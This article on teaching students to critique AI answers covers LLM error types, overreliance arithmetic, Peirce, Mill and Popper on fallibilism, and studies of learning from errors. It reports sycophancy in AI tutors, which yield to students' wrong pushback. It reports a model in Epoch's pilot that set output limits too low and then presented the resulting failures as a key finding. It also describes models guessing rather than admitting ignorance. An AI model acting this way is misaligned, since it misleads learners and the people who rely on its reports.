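# Human and AI fallibility in education: teaching students to critique AI answers

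## How people and AI systems go wrong, and what it means to rely on either

School and university students now ask chatbots many of their questions. A chatbot is a conversational large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. Most of its answers to schoolwork are right, but some are wrong, and students have to tell which while they are still learning the subject. Teachers know more, but they make mistakes too. Teaching students to critique AI answers therefore starts from fallibilism, the view that any belief, however well supported, may turn out to be wrong and should stay open to correction. This applies to students' own beliefs as much as to a chatbot's answers.

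### How a language model produces text

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its probabilities fit a huge collection of text as closely as possible. In post-training, they refine the model so that it answers questions and follows instructions, often using ratings from people who compare its answers.

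A language model can learn grammar and tone from patterns in millions of examples, but many facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so if the date appears once or never in the training text, the model can only produce something that looks like a date. They prove that a model's rate of false statements after pretraining is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid and invalid statements. This gives a rule of thumb for facts without patterns: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

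Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Students bluff in written exams for the same reason.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a mathematical result by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of such errors on all possible inputs. The result doesn't establish how common the errors are on the inputs that matter to a school. The same article cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches their accuracy. However, the wording of their answers often doesn't reflect this internal confidence.

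### Four kinds of AI error

In January 2024, seventy students in an introductory statistics course took a mock exam at the University of Munich on a platform that sent their answers and the lecturers' correct solutions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and returned written feedback. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch checked all 2,389 feedback messages and found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7% (*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, 2025). GPT-4 is long out of date and so is the percentage, but the mistakes were of several kinds that are still worth knowing.

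Fabrication, often called hallucination, is false content, such as an invented source, that an LLM presents as fact. For example, some LLM feedback on an exam question about a table of dog and cat owners discussed birds and fish. That error is easy to catch, but an invented reference is harder because it looks like a real one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three plausible titles with three different years, all wrong. None of the three searched the web, though current chatbots often do.

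Reasoning is faulty when its steps do not support the conclusion or do not fit together. The Munich lecturers' solution used a shortcut formula for chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two variables are associated. In 14 messages, the feedback gave that formula but then explained a different procedure, which begins by calculating expected values. Both methods are valid, but a first-semester student trying to follow the explanation would not find its steps in the formula.

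An answer has an error from missing context when it would be right in other circumstances or omits the conditions it depends on. A regression question in Munich coded "children in the household" as 1 for yes and 0 for no, but 30 feedback messages treated the variable as the number of children. Bennett and Royce (2026), in *What if AI Gets it Wrong?*, describe a physics lesson in which a chatbot gives equations for projectile motion without saying that they assume no air resistance. The omission hardly matters for a steel ball but makes the answer useless for a feather.

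The fourth kind, sycophancy, is the tendency of an AI system to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It probably comes from post-training, since human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested for it with scripted dialogues in six school and university subjects. A simulated student states a misconception, the AI tutor replies, the student pushes back, and only the tutor's second reply counts. The student might appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), plead to be spared embarrassment, or use advanced jargon that does not belong in the lesson. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to the student in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. Their totals were almost the same, but GPT-5.2 gave in most often to the plea (18.1%) and Claude to the jargon (17.9%). The researchers built the dialogues to provoke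 agreement, so the 14.1% figure does not estimate how often AI tutors give in to real students.

A student can sway a model's answer without arguing. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, found that mentioning a wrong answer in the question lowered a model's accuracy by up to 15%, and mentioning the right one raised it by nearly as much. The effect was much larger in small, cheap models than in full-sized ones. This puts weaker students at a disadvantage because, according to *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a system that mirrors its users reinforces their errors as well as their correct knowledge.

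The harm an error does depends partly on whether the student can see it. Herklotz and colleagues separate mistakes that mostly irritate, like a garbled word or a rejected correct answer, from well-phrased but wrong explanations of a concept, which a beginner may absorb. The bad feedback went mainly to students who had answered wrongly, and they were the least equipped to recognise it. By calculation from the paper's figures, about 11% of the messages responding to a wrong answer contained an error, against fewer than 3% of those responding to a correct one.

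### How people go wrong

Novices often have wrong ideas as well as gaps in their knowledge. Research on science teaching has documented these misconceptions, which seem to fit experience and persist after instruction. Many physics students believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Biology students explain a trait by its purpose, as if giraffes had grown long necks in order to reach leaves. Beginning programmers confuse what a line of code looks like with what the computer does when it runs. A student with a misconception may reject a chatbot's correct explanation because it conflicts with what she already believes.

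A student may also be overconfident, which is a failure of calibration. If she feels 90% certain of answers that turn out right 60% of the time, she is overconfident by 30 points. A chatbot can make this worse because its explanations are nearly always smooth. Kasneci and Kasneci cite the psychologist Robert Bjork's work on memory for the point that smooth explanations can inflate learners' confidence in what they know.

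The opposite mistake is to trust the machine too much. Automation bias, a term from research on pilots and cockpit computers, is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It can lead to two kinds of error. A student makes an error of commission if she solves a problem correctly but crosses out her answer because the chatbot gives a different one. She risks an error of omission if she asks a chatbot to proofread her essay and never rereads the paragraphs it left unmarked. The same student can be overconfident about topics she thinks she knows and show automation bias on topics she would rather hand over. Classrooms may encourage automation bias. Herklotz and colleagues suspect that students are not used to the idea that material they receive in a course could be wrong.

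Yet teachers' material is sometimes wrong or missing something important. Ten of the Munich students correctly wrote that each additional euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more holiday spending, but GPT-4's feedback gave the right figure as 30 cents. It very probably rejected their answer because the lecturers' answer key gave "30 cents", and neither the key nor the question included a rule for converting between euros and cents. The researchers' checking was imperfect too. One of them, who also grades the real exam, marked which feedback messages were faulty. When a colleague reviewed the marks, the two disagreed on eight and changed five.

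### How accurate AI is in late 2026

The strongest models now solve most school problems and many university ones. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that LLMs came close to full marks on a Python course's assignments at every level of difficulty. On the medium and hard questions of a game theory course, earlier models did less well, but newer ones did progressively better.

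AI models still handle some kinds of questions worse than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. They scored between about 71% and 80%, and their scores fell far more on questions with figures than when the language changed between Persian and English. Newer models probably do better, but a student who photographs a circuit diagram still has more reason to be careful with the answer than one who types in an equation.

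Factual recall is another such spot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, asks difficult factual questions and records what a model does when it lacks the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model with nearly the best factual knowledge on the market. This does not mean 59% of its answers are false. A model that answers 65 of 100 hard questions correctly and has a rate of 60% gives 21 wrong answers and withholds or only partly gives the other 14. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the benchmark, 4%, so products that look alike to a student differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the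 answer.

Models fall furthest short on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks and graded them by the criteria it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A student who mistakes a faulty instrument's readings for a discovery makes the same error. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

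Students now see fewer AI errors than they did in 2023, but the errors come after long runs of correct answers and in the same confident tone. They tend to lie in an unstated assumption, a misread figure or a judgement about what matters, so a quick look will not find them. A student may also be using a small free model that is much weaker than the ones in the news.

### Overreliance, under-reliance and selective reliance

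The chatbot is usually right, so a student can go wrong by doubting it as well as by believing it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Selective reliance, the goal of most teaching in this area, is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with counts from an invented example of 100 questions.

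| | Student accepts the answer | Student rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Selective reliance: 80 | Under-reliance: 10 |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance: 5 | Selective reliance: 5 |

In the example, the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The student alone would answer 60 correctly, and her chance of success is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. If she accepts every AI answer, she scores 90. Suppose instead that she doubts 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 10 of the 90 right ones, and replaces them with her own. She keeps 80 right answers from the AI. Of the questions she answers herself, she gets 3 of the 5 the AI got wrong and 6 of the 10 it got right, for a total of 80 + 3 + 6 = 89.

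She lost a point even though she doubted half of the wrong answers and only a ninth of the right ones. Right answers were so common that they still made up 10 of the 15 she doubted. On those 15 questions, the AI's accuracy was 67% and hers was 60%. Students improve their scores by replacing the AI's answers with their own only on questions where they are more accurate than the AI.

The same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones becomes less useful as the AI improves. If she again doubts half of the wrong answers and a ninth of the right ones, the totals are as follows.

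| AI answers right, of 100 | Score if she accepts everything | Score if she doubts and substitutes her own |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | about 76 |
| 90 | 90 | 89 |
| 98 | 98 | about 94 |

A moderately sceptical student gained from trusting her own guesses over a weak chatbot's answers, but with a strong chatbot she loses by doing so, unless she resolves her doubts with something better than a guess. Suppose the AI is right on 90 questions out of 100, and she looks up the 15 answers she doubts. If the textbook settles every one, she scores 95. She still gets five wrong because she never suspected those answers, and a better way of checking the doubtful ones would not catch them.

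A second chatbot may not be a reliable check on the first. Kasneci and Kasneci used GPT-5.2 and Claude to judge the tutors' replies. In the final count, which human reviewers corrected, 322 of GPT-5.2's replies and 210 of Claude's were sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had passed all 322 of its own and 200 of Claude's, which suggests a lenient standard more than favouritism.

Real students will do better or worse than the one in the example. Questions the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, which would push a student's success on them below 60%. But she may doubt an answer because she knows the topic well, and then her replacement is more likely to be right than her average answer. Researchers study how many wrong answers students notice by planting errors in AI output. The arithmetic also counts only the correct answers handed in. A student who accepts every AI answer hands in 90 correct answers,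 but if she learns nothing from them, she still gets 60 on an exam without the chatbot.

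## Why teach from error: arguments from philosophy and learning research

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who accept a true opinion on authority, and could not defend it against the simplest objection, do not know it to be true. Like the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper, he thought that people come to know things largely by finding and correcting mistakes. Later writers on education turned this idea into a theory of teaching, and psychologists tested whether studying errors helps people learn.

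### Peirce, Mill and Popper on error

Peirce set out his account of inquiry in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), before he coined the word fallibilism later that century. He describes doubt as an irritation and belief as a calm state that guides action. Inquiry is the struggle to get from doubt to belief, and people go about it in four ways. They cling to what they already think, accept what an institution tells them, adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, or test their ideas against something that their thinking cannot change. Clinging fails once a person meets others who disagree and whose opinions seem as good as his own. Authority fails because no institution can settle every question, and some people notice that people in other countries and centuries believed otherwise. Going by what seems reasonable makes inquiry a matter of taste. Only with testing, which Peirce identifies with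 science, can people apply the method badly and discover their mistake by testing further.

Students use all four methods with chatbots. One student keeps her misconception whatever the chatbot replies, another believes the answer because a powerful AI gave it, a third accepts it because it reads well, and a fourth checks it by substituting it into the equation.

Peirce also thought that inquiry needs "a real and living doubt", and that putting a statement in the form of a question does not produce one. He therefore rejected the advice of philosophers who told people to begin by questioning everything. By the same reasoning, students need a reason to doubt a particular sentence in an AI answer, such as a result that contradicts the textbook, and telling them to "be critical of AI" does not give them one.

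Even very strong evidence falls short of certainty, and Peirce expected his audience to find the gap trivial. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* he replies that people who treat a theory as certain have no place for facts that don't fit it, so they discard them. His example is mechanics, where measurements agree closely with the laws but could never show that particles don't swerve by an amount too small to detect. He adds that nobody may explain an odd observation by calling it a random irregularity, because that also ends the inquiry. A student who dismisses a strange answer with "the AI hallucinated" may be making this mistake, since the strange answer is sometimes right.

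In *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*, Pelkey distinguishes Peirce's first rule, which concerns what the learner lacks and wants, from the advice that follows from it, not to block the way of inquiry. Peirce put the point more simply in a manuscript on logic: "The first condition of learning is to know that we are ignorant."

Mill was more interested in how other people's disagreement helps us. He observed that everyone admits to being fallible, yet "few think it necessary to take any precautions against their own fallibility". He argued that human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct it, through experience and through discussion of what the experience means. He therefore wanted every opinion to face opponents. An unpopular opinion may be true, or it may hold the part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even a false opinion is useful, because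 "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", and arguing against the opinion keeps people aware of why they believe what they do.

Mill thought students should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, because a teacher who presents an argument together with its refutation makes it look weaker than it is. If no opponents exist, he wrote, someone has to invent them and supply the best arguments possible. He wanted teachers to find some "contrivance" that would confront learners with the difficulties of a question as forcefully as a real opponent would, and he admired Socrates' dialogues for doing so. A plausible wrong answer from a chatbot could serve this purpose, although it would not come from someone who believes it.

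Mill made an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side" and a student can learn the grounds of a theorem from its proof. Yet most of the experiments on learning from errors described below used mathematics. He was right that a theorem has no serious opponents, but many students hold beliefs that conflict with it, and a proof does not necessarily change those beliefs.

Popper started from the logical point that a general claim can pass any number of tests and still be false, while one real counterexample refutes it. For example, the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always a prime number holds for every whole number n from 0 to 39, then fails at 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Popper described science as a sequence of conjectures and refutations, in which people propose bold guesses and then try to prove them wrong. Experiments are less clear-cut than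 arithmetic, because the observation that contradicts a theory may itself be mistaken. *Popper, Perkinson, Pedagogy, and Authority* (2004), a set of university lecture notes, stresses that Popper allowed for this and knew that scientists often keep a theory despite conflicting evidence.

In a 1960 lecture, *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, Popper argued that philosophers should ask how we can hope to detect and eliminate error, instead of asking, as they had, which sources of knowledge are best. Suppose a newspaper reports that the prime minister is returning to London early. A doubtful reader could ask the editor where the story came from, then ask who took the telephone call and how that person recognised the caller's voice, and so on without end. It is quicker to ring a friend in the prime minister's office. Popper recommends checking the claim itself where possible, except in history,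 where checking a claim usually means going back to documents.

He also wrote that a contradiction shows a claim is false and obscurity may indicate a mistake, but that neither clarity nor consistency proves a claim true. This warning is useful for chatbots, whose wrong answers are usually clear and often consistent.

### Why fallible sources are not equally unreliable

Popper held that no source has authority and that every source sometimes leads us into error. In the same lecture he wrote that papers in the *Physical Review* have "more authority" on a problem in physics than an article in *The Times*. These statements are compatible because publishing an answer in a journal doesn't settle a question, but some journals are right much more often than others. A fallible source is one with some chance of error, and the size of that chance varies with the topic. The *Physical Review*, for example,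 would be a poor guide to the prime minister's travel plans.

A hypothetical example shows how a student can use this difference. Suppose that on a certain type of question her textbook is wrong once in 200 times and her chatbot once in 50, and that their errors are unrelated. The chance that the chatbot is wrong and the textbook right is 0.02 × 0.995, or about 2%. The chance of the reverse is 0.005 × 0.98, or about 0.5%. So when the two disagree, the chatbot is about four times as likely to be the one that is wrong, and a student with no time to check should go with the textbook. But in about one disagreement out of five, the textbook has the mistake. A class that always sides with the textbook would never find those cases. Concluding only that "everything can be wrong" would ignore how much more likely the textbook is to be right.

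Students rarely know such figures, which change with the chatbot and the subject. Mill suggests another way to compare sources. He thought a person's judgement deserves confidence if that person has listened to criticism and corrected their mistakes. A textbook in its sixth edition has had some criticism and correction, while a paragraph a chatbot has just written may not have been checked by anyone.

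### From Popper to the classroom

Schools have often hidden fallibility from students. A 1995 essay in Education Week criticized textbooks for presenting facts as indisputable, without indicating who discovered them or how, and with "no hint of the possibilities of error". The American educationist Henry Perkinson blamed a false theory of knowledge, in which the mind is a bucket that the teacher fills. He set out an alternative in *Teachers Without Goals, Students Without Purposes* (1993), which *Popper, Perkinson, Pedagogy, and Authority* quotes at length. He argued that students never simply receive knowledge, but create it by changing their existing beliefs when they discover something wrong with them.

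In the publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's, the teacher presents information, draws out the students' responses, and then works with those responses. Perkinson wanted students to respond critically, by looking for arguments and counterexamples that would refute the textbook or the lecture. Their criticisms depend on their own understanding, so a bad criticism shows the teacher where a student has gone wrong. For example, a student might object that a thrown ball must have a forward force on it because it is still moving forward. The objection is mistaken, but it shows the teacher that she needs help with how force relates to motion.

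In *Learning, Teaching and Education Research in the 21st Century* (2012), the British educationist Joanna Swann builds on Popper's scheme of problem, trial solution, error elimination and new problem. Learners find that an expectation has failed, invent a new one and test it. Swann also wants students to formulate some of the problems themselves, with the teacher's help. For example, a biology student might ask why giraffes have long necks and propose that their ancestors stretched to reach leaves and passed the extra length on. A classmate objects that the children of weightlifters are not born muscular. The class then has a new problem, which is to explain where inherited differences in neck length come from if not from stretching.

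Some of this theory is overstated. Perkinson wrote that teachers should have no goals, only an "agenda", meaning a part of the student's knowledge to improve, and the lecture notes reasonably ask whether the two really differ. According to the extracts in *Fallibilism, Pedagogy, and Power*, *Teachers Without Goals* also denies that teaching has a correct starting point or sequence, on the grounds that knowledge has no foundations. This does not follow, because even if algebra has no ultimate foundation, a student who cannot multiply out brackets will struggle to criticise a proof that depends on it.

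Perkinson's central claim is that teachers cannot transmit knowledge. This is true in the sense that students have to interpret what they hear for themselves, but it does not make telling ineffective. Popper himself thought that we learn most of what we know from example, books and being told, and that we learn how to criticise in the same way. Perkinson and Swann argue mainly from philosophy, so we cannot tell from their argument how much criticism a beginner can manage.

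### The objection from dependence

The philosopher John Hardwig defended deference to experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the studies and could not judge them if they did. They still have a good reason for the belief, which is that experts have good reasons for it. If they insisted on weighing the evidence themselves, their beliefs would be less well supported. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Experts also have to rely on others outside their own specialty. He cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could vouch for all of it.

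The objection is serious for a novice using a chatbot. A student needs to know some statistics to see that an explanation of chi-squared does not match its formula, but she came to the chatbot to learn statistics. The student in the earlier arithmetic example lost a point by replacing a strong AI's answers with her own guesses. A policy of criticising everything seems to require beginners to do what they are worst at.

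Mill considered a version of this objection, that experts should know all the arguments but ordinary people can trust the experts. He answered that even then somebody must be free to state the objections, or the experts could not know that they had answered them. This is a good defence of free speech, but it doesn't show that novices need to study the objections themselves, because scientists can criticise one another in public while schoolchildren learn the results.

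Popper's list of errors is more helpful, because it is often easier to show that an answer is wrong than to find the right one. A student who cannot solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it, and one who cannot derive a formula can notice that it gives a negative mass. But such tests catch only some errors. In the Munich exam, the feedback that treated "children in the household" as a number of children contained no obvious contradiction. Only a student who knew how the course had coded the variable, and what that coding meant, could see the problem.

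A third answer is that deferring well also takes judgement. Hardwig argues that a layperson needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. She can rely on a doctor's degree and licence, but a chatbot gives medical facts, legal advice and film reviews in the same assured voice, so she has to learn where it tends to fail and how to look for independent confirmation. Hardwig could accept this, since the layperson would still depend on others, but with better judgement.

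Peirce tells of a friend who begged him not to read a newspaper that might change his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no specialist in economics and that bad arguments might easily deceive him. The friend was right about the danger, but following his advice would have kept Peirce from ever becoming a specialist. Hardwig's argument concerns what a person should believe now, but a school also has to consider what she will be able to judge later. A medical student should follow the senior doctor's dosage, but she should also practise finding mistakes in old case notes. Her mistaken criticisms do no harm there as long as someone competent responds to them. A chatbot is a doubtful substitute because it may accept a mistaken objection.

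### What experiments on errors found

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists followed B. F. Skinner in advising teachers to keep errors out of lessons in case students learned them. Later experiments mostly contradict this advice, under certain conditions. They often used erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing a mistake that students must find and explain.

| Line | Worked solution |
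|---|---|
| 1 | 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 |
| 2 | 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 |
| 3 | x − 4 = 5 |
| 4 | x = 9 |

Whoever wrote this multiplied x by 3 and forgot to multiply the 4. The later steps are faultless, so a student who checks only the end of the solution will find nothing. A teacher could add these prompts:

1. Put x = 9 into line 1. What do you get on each side? (The left side gives 15 and the right side 23, so there is a mistake somewhere.)
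2. Which line is the first that does not follow from the one before? Try x = 5 in 3(x − 4) and in 3x − 4. (They give 3 and 11.)
3. Why might someone have written line 2? What does the 3 outside the bracket apply to?
4. Correct line 2, solve the equation and check the result. (Line 2 becomes 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, so x = 17, and both sides of line 1 equal 39.)
5. Could this mistake ever do no harm? (Yes, if the number outside the bracket is 1 or the number subtracted inside it is 0.)

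The substitution gives a beginner a reason to doubt the solution before she knows where the mistake is. Asking why someone might write line 2 matters most if she would have written it herself.

Comparing a wrong solution with a right one can help even young children. In *The effectiveness of using incorrect examples to support learning about decimal magnitude*, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) taught 74 fourth and fifth graders. Some compared correct examples with incorrect ones, while others compared two correct examples. The children who saw errors learned the correct procedures better, remembered more of the concepts and had fewer misconceptions afterwards. Children who knew little about decimals at the start benefited as much as the rest.

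Booth, Lange, Koedinger and Newton (2013) ran experiments in algebra classes that already used a computer tutor. In *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, they report that students who explained worked examples as well as practising understood the concepts better than students who only practised. In a second experiment, incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, seemed especially useful for conceptual understanding.

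The benefit of studying errors may not appear at once. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) assigned 390 middle-school students either to find, explain and fix errors in decimal problems or to solve the same problems and explain their solutions. Both groups got feedback and did equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the students who had studied errors scored a third of a standard deviation higher (d = 0.33). They had also liked their lessons less, so a teacher who judged by the first test or by student satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

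Novices do not always benefit from studying errors. In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) gave university students probability problems. Students with some knowledge of the topic did better on unfamiliar problems after studying a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, while those with little did better after studying only correct ones. Marking the errors helped the weaker students. The children learning decimals, by contrast, always had a correct example for comparison. Beginners can apparently learn from an error shown beside the right answer, but may learn nothing from searching for errors they cannot recognise.

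Prompting students to explain is useful in its own right. Self-explanation means explaining to oneself why a step is correct or a statement is true. In *Inducing Self-Explanation*, Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 64 studies and found that prompted students outperformed unprompted ones by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. In experiments by the psychologist Robert Siegler, children who explained both why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong learned more than children who explained only the right ones.

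Research on memory suggests that students can correct even errors they are confident about. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors committed with high confidence are hypercorrected*, asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence, showed them the correct answers and tested them again. People were more likely to correct the errors they had been surest of. Surprise probably makes them more attentive, and they may also know more about topics on which they feel confident. Janet Metcalfe's review *Learning from Errors* (2017) emphasises that the correction is essential. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that the advantage for confident errors lasted a week, but that people who had forgotten the correct answer tended to return to their original error. A misconception about force, which affects how a student sees every moving object, is probably harder to correct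 than a single wrong fact.

If these results carry over to chatbots, students should learn most from a wrong AI solution when it contains a mistake they might make themselves, when they have to explain the mistake, and when they see a correct solution before the lesson ends. Beginners should have the error marked for them or be given a correct solution to compare it with. Telling them only that the AI may be wrong somewhere should help them least. Later studies have had students critique AI solutions in real courses.

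### Children teaching a robot that makes mistakes

An experiment from the University of Waterloo in Canada comes closer to a student correcting a machine. *Teaching social robots* (2025) describes how 114 children aged 8 to 11 each spent an hour with a small humanoid robot called Beta. A researcher behind a one-way mirror controlled Beta from a script, so it was not a chatbot. The children had to teach Beta where various aliens came from, using a printed key that showed the aliens' planets, countries, provinces and cities. They showed Beta 20 cards, each with a picture of an alien, and asked where the alien lived.

 

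The researchers varied Beta's answers between three groups. The first group taught a robot that was always right. In the second, Beta made mistakes typical of a learner, getting the first question of each kind wrong and the next one right, as if it had learned from the correction. In the third, Beta got the first question of each kind right, then failed on one it could have worked out from that answer. Beta made the same number of mistakes in the second and third groups. Afterwards the researchers took the key away and asked the children to place eight aliens themselves.

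| Beta's behaviour | Children | Average score out of 8 | Teaching actions per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 37 | 4.43 | 1.31 |
| Typical mistakes | 39 | 4.69 | 1.78 |
| Atypical mistakes | 38 | 5.87 | 1.72 |

The children who taught the oddly behaving robot learned the most, 0.76 standard deviations more than the group with the faultless robot and 0.66 more than the group whose robot made typical mistakes. Typical mistakes gave no significant advantage over no mistakes. Mistakes of either kind led children to teach more, for example by giving Beta the right answer or explaining the rule, but the extra teaching did not account for the difference in scores. The researchers suspect that the strange pattern surprised the children and made them attend more closely to the material. This explanation would fit Metcalfe's findings and Peirce's view of doubt, but the experiment did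 not measure surprise.

The robot's mistakes also seem to have made it harder for children to judge their own progress. The correlation between how much children thought they had learned and how much they had actually learned was 0.52 with the faultless robot, 0.15 with the typical learner, and 0.01 with the atypical one, whose group learned the most.

A chatbot that solves a hard problem and then gets an easy one wrong behaves more like the atypical robot than like a human beginner. But the test came minutes after the lesson and covered invented facts. The children could also check every answer against a key while they taught, which a student questioning a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic usually can't do.

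## Planted-error experiments: do learners notice when an AI is wrong?

Students using a chatbot rarely have an answer key, but they can usually check its answers with a textbook or search engine. To find out whether they do, researchers plant errors in the chatbot's output. Because the researchers know where each mistake is, they can count how many learners catch it and compare learners who saw errors with those who saw only correct answers.

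### A statistics chatbot with built-in mistakes

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics in a Coursera-like online learning environment. They recruited 177 college students and adult learners, who worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help when they wanted it. The researchers programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topic, except for a comparison group, which saw no errors.

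Learners could open an online textbook or search the web at any time. The researchers instructed them to report problems using a button under each reply and paid a small bonus for reports. Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology. Those who met errors got 25 to 30% of the affected practice problems right, while the comparison group got 60 to 66% of the same problems right.

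The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers did not randomly assign individuals to groups. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, although only a large difference would produce a gap of 30 points or more.

Some learners probably distrusted an answer without pressing the button. If everyone who reported an error then did as well as the comparison group, at about 63%, their correct answers would account for only 9 or 10 of the 25 to 30 percentage points. The rest must have come from people who reported nothing, perhaps because they ignored the chatbot or worked the problem out another way. The 15% figure measures only reporting, so it likely understates how many learners resisted the errors.

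In surveys and interviews, many learners said they looked something up only if the chatbot contradicted what they already believed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may have no belief for the error to contradict, or may already believe the error. For example, many students think that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If a chatbot defines it that way, they will see no reason to check the definition.

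Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Li says its eloquent and confident replies made it seem competent. Participants who trusted it less reported errors correctly more often, but this doesn't prove that distrust helps, because people who know more statistics may both trust a chatbot less and find more of its mistakes. The bonus gave everyone a reason to look for errors in general, but it didn't give them a reason to doubt one statement more than another, which Peirce thought inquiry needs.

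Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and people who knew less about the subject. Because these groups differ, counting reports is a poor way to find out whom a faulty chatbot harms. The same unnoticed error will do more harm to a student who relies on the chatbot for a whole solution than to one who relies on it for a single definition.

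Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at the subject. A learner who keeps getting problems wrong because of the chatbot's errors may conclude that she is bad at statistics.

Li suggests that teachers keep such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, and introduce them once students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This agrees with Große and Renkl's finding that weaker students learned little from unmarked errors. Li's team has since tried making the chatbot's replies shorter or more hesitant instead, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

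### Vague answers in school science

An answer can be useless without containing a false statement. If a pupil asks why leaves fall in autumn and reads that autumn is the season when trees shed their leaves, she has learned nothing. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied whether pupils notice answers like this. They let 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 use ChatGPT 3.5, now long obsolete, on six science problems and judged the quality of its replies, without planting any errors.

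Each problem came on paper with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of the suggestions were precise, and half were vague or lacked context in ways likely to produce a poor answer. The pupils said whether they thought the suggestion was good, then used it or wrote their own. They rated each of the chatbot's replies on a three-point scale, then explained the science in up to three sentences of their own. The researchers sorted the replies into high-level ones, which explained a mechanism or supported an inference, and low-level ones, which were vague or circular or gave only isolated facts.

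The wording of the question greatly affected the quality of the reply. The precise suggestions produced a high-level reply 84.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the pupils' own questions and 31.1% for the poor suggestions. Yet the pupils gave one of the top two ratings to 71.4% of the low-level replies, almost as often as to the high-level ones (75.9%). Their ability to tell the two apart averaged 0.07 on a standard measure where zero means guessing.

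These figures exaggerate how badly the pupils did. The middle rating meant "general/incomplete", which accurately describes a vague answer. A pupil who gave every vague reply the middle rating and every good reply the top one would have judged them all correctly, but the analysis would have counted her as unable to tell them apart.

The pupils' next actions are better evidence. Only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up questions, for a total of 22. Even when pupils correctly rated a reply as unsatisfactory, they followed it up only 31.8% of the time. They also used about three quarters of the suggested questions they had called bad. Some pupils evidently noticed that something was wrong but did not act on it. On average, the pupils produced a good explanation for about half of the problems. A later experiment, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), tried to improve such habits with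 a lesson on AI.

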